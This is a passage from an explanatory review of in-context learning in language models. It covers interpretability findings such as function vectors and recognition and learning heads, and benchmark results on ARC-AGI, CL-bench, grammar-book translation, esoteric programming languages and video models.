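The table shows the effect of adding this vector about a third of the way through the network. The scores are average accuracy, in per cent, on six tasks, including opposites, capitals and French translation. They cover only questions the model got right with ten ordinary demonstrations.

| Model | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled answers | With vector |
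|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion parameters | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J wrote about tulips and windmills, but with the capitals vector it wrote about Amsterdam. Hendel, Geva and Globerson independently found similar "task vectors" in 2023. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), task vectors come from the whole list of numbers at a position instead of from selected attention heads.

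The capitals vector is the same for every country, so the fact that Amsterdam is the Dutch capital must come from the weights. A vector like this is therefore evidence of task recognition. But it holds more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues rebuilt the vector for opposites from the 100 words it most strongly favoured, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%.

Function vectors can sometimes be combined. Todd and colleagues tried to get GPT-J to name the capital of the last country in a list by taking the vector for naming the first country's capital, adding the one for copying the last item and subtracting the one for copying the first. GPT-J scored 60% this way, compared with 32% when it had ten demonstrations of the combined task. The same method scored only 6% for French translation, against 45% with demonstrations, so it works at best occasionally for new combinations of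 familiar tasks. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to work only at the colon just before an answer, and reports no success in using them without demonstrations on Google's Gemma 3 models.

Induction heads and function vectors could both explain few-shot performance. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so when the researchers removed one group, they kept any heads in the top 2% of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it much more, and the gap widened with model size.

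On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the drop in loss later in a text, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both this drop in loss and few-shot accuracy, which the GPT-3 paper tested. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the copying done by induction heads may still help function-vector heads develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. However, Yin and Steinhardt did not test their idea by preventing induction heads from forming.

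### Separate heads for recognition and learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that serve each process. To predict a token, a model compares its final list of numbers with a stored list for each token in its vocabulary. These lists can be treated as directions in space, and the directions for "positive" and "negative" define a plane. If a is a head's output, P projects it onto that plane, and w is the direction for a label, the two scores are:

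recognition = ‖Pa‖

learning = average over wrong labels of a · (w_correct − w_wrong) / ‖Pa‖

An attention head with a high recognition score moves the prediction towards the task's labels in general, while one with a high learning score favours the correct label over the wrong ones.

The main tests used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, seven classification datasets and eight demonstrations. Normally, nearly all of the model's answers were one of the task's labels. When the researchers removed the top 3% of recognition heads, that share fell to about 20% and accuracy collapsed. Removing the top 3% of learning heads lowered the share by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%. The model still mostly gave a valid label, but it picked the wrong one more often.

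"Recognition" here is narrower than in Pan and colleagues' behavioural tests, because it covers only which labels are possible. A head that favours "positive" for a good review would count as a learning head, even though it could be using what the model learned about praise in pretraining. Two further tests make that explanation less likely. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example reviews, removing the learning heads made little difference. When they flipped the labels, removing the learning heads raised accuracy, while removing the recognition heads still drove it close to zero. If the learning heads had carried only ordinary knowledge of sentiment, removing them would have lowered accuracy, so they must have been passing on the reversed rule from the prompt.

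Yang, Cho and Inoue also conclude that induction heads mostly serve recognition, because induction heads overlap with recognition heads and removing either group has similar effects. Part of this overlap follows from how they defined induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads using repeated random tokens, whereas Yang, Cho and Inoue measured how much attention went from the final colon to the example labels. Heads that gather information about the possible labels would score well on this measure even if they were poor at copying sequences.

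Recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, but learning heads varied. In a prompt that combined capitals with opposites, such as "France, big → Paris, small", removing the recognition heads for one half also hurt performance on the other, while removing the learning heads for one half hardly affected the other. These models therefore seem to use more general machinery to identify the kind of answer, and heads that differ by task to choose the right one. That fits the uneven results of behavioural tests better than a single all-purpose learning mechanism would.

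The separation may also be relevant to the competition between recognition and learning during pretraining. Wang and colleagues suggested that this competition is milder in larger models because they have enough capacity for each ability to use its own neurons. But the researchers measured only the models' answers, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

### From copying to composing

Classifying reviews leaves some doubt about what a model already knew. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used invented words and endings that changed with every prompt. In one example, "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt gives "big one zud = zud-or-um" and examples of two other combinations, then asks for "big many wug". A model that follows the definitions would answer "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the ending of the closest example would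 answer "wug-or-um".

Of 17 models with up to 13 billion parameters, six clearly favoured the copied answer, eight the correct one, and three fell in between. Size alone did not determine which answer a model favoured. Pythia with 12 billion parameters usually copied, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion usually favoured the correct form. Qwen3 with 8 billion wrote the correct form on 93% of prompts. Producing the correct form is small-scale task learning, because neither the endings' meanings nor the finished word could have come from the training text.

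To see what drove each answer, the researchers stopped the answer position from attending to chosen parts of the prompt. Blocking the closest example's ending made a Pythia model switch to the correct form. Blocking the word "many" in the question made the larger Qwen3 model switch to the copied form. The researchers also patched in activity from a question with "one" instead of "many". Pythia models then produced the new answer 59% to 69% of the time when it already appeared in the prompt, but never more than 8% of the time when they had to form it themselves.

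Saved copies of OLMo-2-7B show the abilities arriving at very different times:

| Stage | Training tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new word on 85% of prompts | 11 |
| Gives the first attribute's ending correctly on 70% | 76 |
| Writes combinations shown in the prompt on 50% | 224 |
| Gives the second attribute's ending correctly on 70% | 338 |
| The question affects the choice more than the closest example does | 336–630 |
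| Picks the unseen combination from four options more than 25% of the time | 1,464 |
| Writes the unseen combination on 15% | 3,586 |

For roughly a trillion tokens, this model would have scored at or below chance on a multiple-choice test, even as its use of the prompt changed substantially. Seven of 17 training runs ended with accuracy above chance. In each of those seven, the model had begun to give the question more weight than the closest example by the time accuracy passed chance, although in some runs the balance later fluctuated. But the changes don't have to happen in this order. When the researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model directly on the task, the two changes happened together or accuracy rose first.

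Several controls support the distinction between copying and composing. The six models tested stayed in the same order when arbitrary codes replaced the endings. They also did so with real noun endings from Southern Quechua, as long as each ending was a separate token. In ordinary Quechua spelling, where tokens often cross the boundary between word and ending, most models rarely ranked the correct form first. Deleting the closest example weakened the copied answer in most of the models tested, while deleting unrelated lines had little effect.

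Suppressing copying was not enough to make a Pythia model compose unseen forms reliably. Disrupting 16 of its induction heads raised the rate at which it chose the correct next ending from 18% to 49%, but the rate at which it wrote the whole unseen form rose only from 5% to 11%. Further training worked better for SmolLM2-1.7B, which went from mostly copying to almost always writing the correct form when documents that defined and used invented endings made up 3% of that training. In a smaller model, such documents worked about as well even when every requested combination had already appeared in them. But five larger models trained on similar documents showed no consistent gain on other tests of composition. They had learned to apply new definitions in a practised format, which takes more than recall, but this is far from a general ability to learn rules.

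### What the methods miss

The largest model in these experiments was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, less than half the size of GPT-3, and only the work on function vectors used it. The study of recognition and learning heads tested models with up to 34 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot run such tests on the leading commercial models because companies keep the weights private.

Model size also makes the results harder to interpret. If several heads do similar work, removing one can have little effect because the others compensate. In the word-ending task, no set of five heads accounted for most of the effect of blocking the relevant words. Methods that search only among attention heads can also miss what happens in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold about two-thirds of GPT-3's weights. Failing to find a general learning mechanism among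 the heads is therefore weak evidence that a large model lacks one.

Most of the tasks also had answers of one or a few tokens. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so its method may depend on the steps it writes as well as on computation inside the network. None of these experiments traced a computation of that length.

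## How recent models cope with tasks new to them

Outside researchers cannot examine the inner workings of the leading models of 2025 and 2026, but they can set them problems that nobody has published. The best-known collection of such problems grew out of Chollet's objection to judging intelligence by skill at known tasks. He defined it instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, for a given level of skill:

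intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty measures how much the test differs from what the system encountered while learning. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is what it sees of the task. By this measure, a system that masters a game in three rounds is more intelligent than one that needs three million to play equally well. For a language model, the denominator also includes relevant pretraining text, so solving a task from three demonstrations is efficient only if pretraining had not already covered the task.

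### A few-shot test made of coloured grids

Chollet built a test to fit this definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. A language model usually receives the grids as rows of digits, and the example pairs make the puzzle a few-shot prompt.

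*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) discusses a puzzle in which every grid has three rows of three squares, with one grey square in each row. In the output, each row is entirely red if its grey square was on the left, yellow if it was in the middle and green if it was on the right. If the grey squares in the new grid are on the right, on the left and in the middle, the answer is a green row, a red row and a yellow row.

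Nothing about a grey square suggests red or green, so the solver can learn the colours only from the demonstrations. The solver must also notice that position is what matters, which makes this a harder case of task learning than matching arbitrary labels to film reviews.

### The record since GPT-3

GPT-3 solved none of these puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, which runs the tests. Years earlier, simple programs that tried one combination of grid operations after another had solved up to 50%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power.

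ARC Prize responded with ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but has puzzles that are harder for AI, and in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games. The table gives scores in per cent, and those from July 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0 | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 | | |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7–87.5 | | |
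| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

The cost of a given score has also fallen steeply. ARC Prize estimated that o3 cost $26 per puzzle for its lower score and $4,560 for its higher one, compared with about $5 for a person. A year later, ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per puzzle on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and that a system the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% for $30 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 then reached 52.9% for $1.90 per puzzle, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

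People average 60% on ARC-AGI-2 according to ARC Prize, although it is unclear which set of puzzles this average covers. Some models score above 90%, well above the human average whichever set it covers. The best models therefore no longer trail ordinary people on this kind of few-shot task, where the solver has to infer rules from a handful of examples.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 provides no demonstrations. The player faces an unfamiliar turn-based game and has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. This is in-context learning from the player's own experience. To measure efficiency, the test compares the number of actions with a human baseline. The Decoder gives the formula for each level:

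score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%. Steps of reasoning between actions cost nothing.

In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes failures that resemble those on counterfactual tasks. The models saw what an action had changed but did not work out the general rule, or they mistook the new game for one they knew from training. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model had set a record of 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, came close to a perfect score.

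Two changes in the testing make this rise look somewhat steeper than it was. One was to the human baseline, which was originally the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck could decide the result against such a tight standard. The comparison with GPT-6 instead used the median player who completed the level. But under the squared formula, even doubling the baseline's number of actions would raise a score at most fourfold, which would still leave GPT-5.5 below 2%.

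The other change matters more. ARC Prize's Standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second set-up, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both, with the model set to different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
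|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights are the same throughout. Astra hardly needed the extra effort when its earlier reasoning was preserved, so much of its trouble in the Standard set-up came from losing that reasoning. GPT-5.6 had shown a similar effect, scoring 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with two general-purpose settings and 7.8% in ARC Prize's own test. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted such settings as fair, provided that they are available to all users and that developers state them along with the cost.

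GPT-6's entry in the results table matches the Provider Adapter run, so it is not directly comparable with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. GPT-6's Standard score of 62.7% is still a very large gain in two months.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In its notes from the Standard runs, it kept track of the game in a shorthand such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, load and direction. It needed little experience of each game, which counts in its favor under Chollet's definition, although relevant knowledge from training would count against it. But the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay people for roughly a thousand completed games at the rates ARC Prize paid its human testers, including session fees.

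ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most situations outside a test lack.

### Solving a puzzle and reusing its rule

A person who has understood the grey-square puzzle can do more than fill in one grid. Beger and colleagues tested whether models can too. For each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle, they asked for five things:

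- a Python program that carries out the rule;
- a judgement on whether each of five pairs of grids follows it;
- a new pair that follows it;
- a repair of a faulty pair;
- an input grid that would produce a given output.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, tested mostly at low reasoning effort, solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. The models' ranking also differed between the two measures. Kimi solved the fewest puzzles, yet it passed all five tests about as often as Claude, which had solved 24 percentage points more.

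Part of this gap is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five independent tests 85% of the time passes all five only 44% of the time. The models passed every test more often than independence would predict, because puzzles that are easy in one form tend to be easy in the others. Beger and colleagues also retested GPT-5.4 ten times on each of 20 non-trivial puzzles where it had passed every test, and it failed at least once on 15 of them.

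They also wrote 50 new puzzles, and no model passed all five tests on these more than 8% of the time. This result counts most against reading the ARC scores as proof of flexible understanding, but there is no good human comparison. They kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it, and did not measure how often people would pass all five tests. The new puzzles were also probably harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, so the drop does not measure the effect of novelty alone.

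Beger and colleagues see evidence of "Potemkin" understanding, an appearance of understanding with none behind it, in cases where a model wrote a correct program but made a mistake elsewhere. In such cases on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the program was consistent with the mistaken answer only 21% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a correct program will nearly always be inconsistent with a wrong answer. Each test also ran in a fresh context, so the model had to infer the rule again each time. The results do show that a model that infers a rule once may fail to infer it the next time. How far this applies to GPT-6 and later models is an open question.

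### Learning from documents

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test whether models can learn from manuals and explanations as well as examples, as most people do in a new job. Domain experts wrote 500 contexts, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone delivery service, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The experts invented material, altered real facts or chose very obscure ones. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so pretraining alone was almost no help.

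When given the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Models did worst, at 11.8%, when they had to find a law in experimental data or work out how a simulated environment behaved. These tasks most resemble few-shot learning because the context gives examples instead of the rule. Many of the failures occurred because models ignored information in the context.

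However, a model fails a task if it misses even one criterion, and each task has 16.6 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion independently 92% of the time would solve only about 25% of such tasks. GPT-5.1 could therefore have earned its score with mostly correct answers, though a legal ruling or safety procedure that is only mostly correct may still be useless.

Later scores are only a little higher. In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models set themselves questions about a context, try to answer them and turn their mistakes into written notes. With these notes, GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.1% to 25.8% and GPT-5.2's from 18.2% to 21.4%. GPT-5.1's starting score was 2.6 points below what Dou and colleagues had measured, so these gains are not much larger than the difference between two studies of the same model. The results are also from April 2026,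 and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so quickly after that that they are a poor guide to what December's models can do.

Translation from a grammar book is an older test of the same ability. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave models material on Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The models translated it moderately well, but worse than a person who had studied the same material. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as that person. Many readers took this result as proof that a model could learn a language from a description of its grammar.

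In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) tested the book's translated sentences separately from its explanations of grammar. Almost all of the benefit came from the translated sentences, and hardly any from the explanations. Fine-tuning a conventional translation model gave comparable results. The finding weakens the claim about learning from explanations but not the case for few-shot learning, because translated sentences are demonstrations. The model must have taken the Kalamang words from them, since it could hardly have known the words already, though matching words and phrases requires much less than mastering a grammar.

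### Programming in unfamiliar languages

Coding agents can edit files and run programs, so they can also learn something new by trying it and seeing what happens. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested six agents on four languages that programmers invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. Befunge-98 arranges instructions on a two-dimensional grid. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them.

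In each language, each agent had 80 short problems, such as sorting a list. It could run its code locally any number of times but had only three chances to submit an answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
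| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

The same six agents score within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in Python projects. Most of the difference between them did not show up on these familiar tasks.

The two best agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge code instead of writing it directly, a method nobody had suggested to them. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose output was 13 times as long and passed every test. Working in Python let the agent name each memory cell and reuse working pieces, instead of keeping track of the pointer through every edit as it had to in raw Brainfuck.

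When Sharma and colleagues forbade it, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as Python.

Weaker agents gained little from a written description of the method. Sonnet still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems with the description, but a small library of Python helper code, with no solutions in it, raised its score to 64. The same library raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 5 to 53, while Haiku reached only 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the method once they were given the tools for it, but could not build those tools themselves.

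Descriptions of all four languages are on the web, so they were not strictly new to the agents, which had just had far less practice with them than with Python. The best agents turned a task they found hard into one they knew well, much as Tong and colleagues' theory of familiar steps would suggest. This is a useful form of adaptation, but it works only when the task can be turned into a familiar one and an interpreter can report errors.

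### Famous theorems and everyday work

Models have also produced results that they could not have retrieved from their training text. In November 2026, AI was instrumental in proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The month before, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reported that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. Because models have had enormous amounts of practice in mathematics, these proofs are better evidence that they can produce new results in a familiar field than that they can learn an unfamiliar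 one.

The same generation of models still makes mistakes on easy questions. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, based on ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered questions. Some drop is unavoidable under this rule because small error rates compound. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the weakness is less general than it appears from the overall scores.

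*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own research work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Graded against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and had difficulty telling which findings mattered. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but they are much closer to ordinary professional work than ARC puzzles are.

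### Which cause deserves the credit

GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, and o3, which came only seven months later, scored 75.7%. Reasoning training is the obvious explanation, and it was Chollet's too. He argued that earlier models could retrieve and apply stored procedures but could not combine them into new ones, whereas o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning until it found one that fitted. He admitted that his account of how o3 works was speculation, but he was firm that a bigger GPT-4 would not have reached that score.

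Two other things had changed, though. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The model also made 6 attempts at each puzzle in the smaller run and 1,024 in the larger one. The extra attempts raised the score by about 12 points and used 172 times the computing power. They therefore explain some of o3's success, but probably not most of it.

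Practice on similar puzzles is harder to rule out. The test puzzles were private, so a model could not learn their answers by training on the public ones, but it could learn the kinds of operation that ARC puzzles use, in the way that Garg and colleagues' small transformers learned new decision trees after training on millions of others. Anthropic reportedly trained Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as well, and Beger and colleagues think other developers probably did the same. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore good evidence that a model can infer new rules of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence that it can infer rules of an unfamiliar kind.

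None of these causes replaces in-context learning, because the weights stay fixed during a test and the rule of a private puzzle is available only in the prompt. Reasoning, tools and repeated attempts help a model make better use of the information in the prompt. The results most relevant to few-shot learning are those on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and the finding about translated sentences in the grammar book. ARC-AGI-3 and the programming tests test learning from feedback, and most of CL-bench tests learning from explanations. The mathematical proofs have little relevance to few-shot learning, since the problems do not depend on a rule that the prompt has to teach.

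GPT-4o's 5% is the best ARC result here for a model without reasoning training. These results give little support to the claim that text prediction alone produces strong few-shot learning of new rules.

### Examples in video

Few-shot learning now extends to some video models. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, gave examples to two commercial video generators, Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, without changing their weights. In one task, the model had to scramble the colours of an image by an artificial rule, which the prompt also stated in words. Without examples, Omni did no better than leaving the image unchanged. One example reduced the error in 31 of 32 prompt formats, and four examples reduced it further in 28.

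An example that showed only the finished image helped almost as much as a full pair. Since a finished image cannot show how the colours changed, much of this first gain looks like task recognition. On grids of cells that evolve by fixed rules, Omni improved more gradually with more examples. That would fit task learning, but Hochlehnert and colleagues caution that such a trend cannot distinguish task learning from task recognition. Adding examples sometimes made the results worse, because the models blended scenes from several examples.
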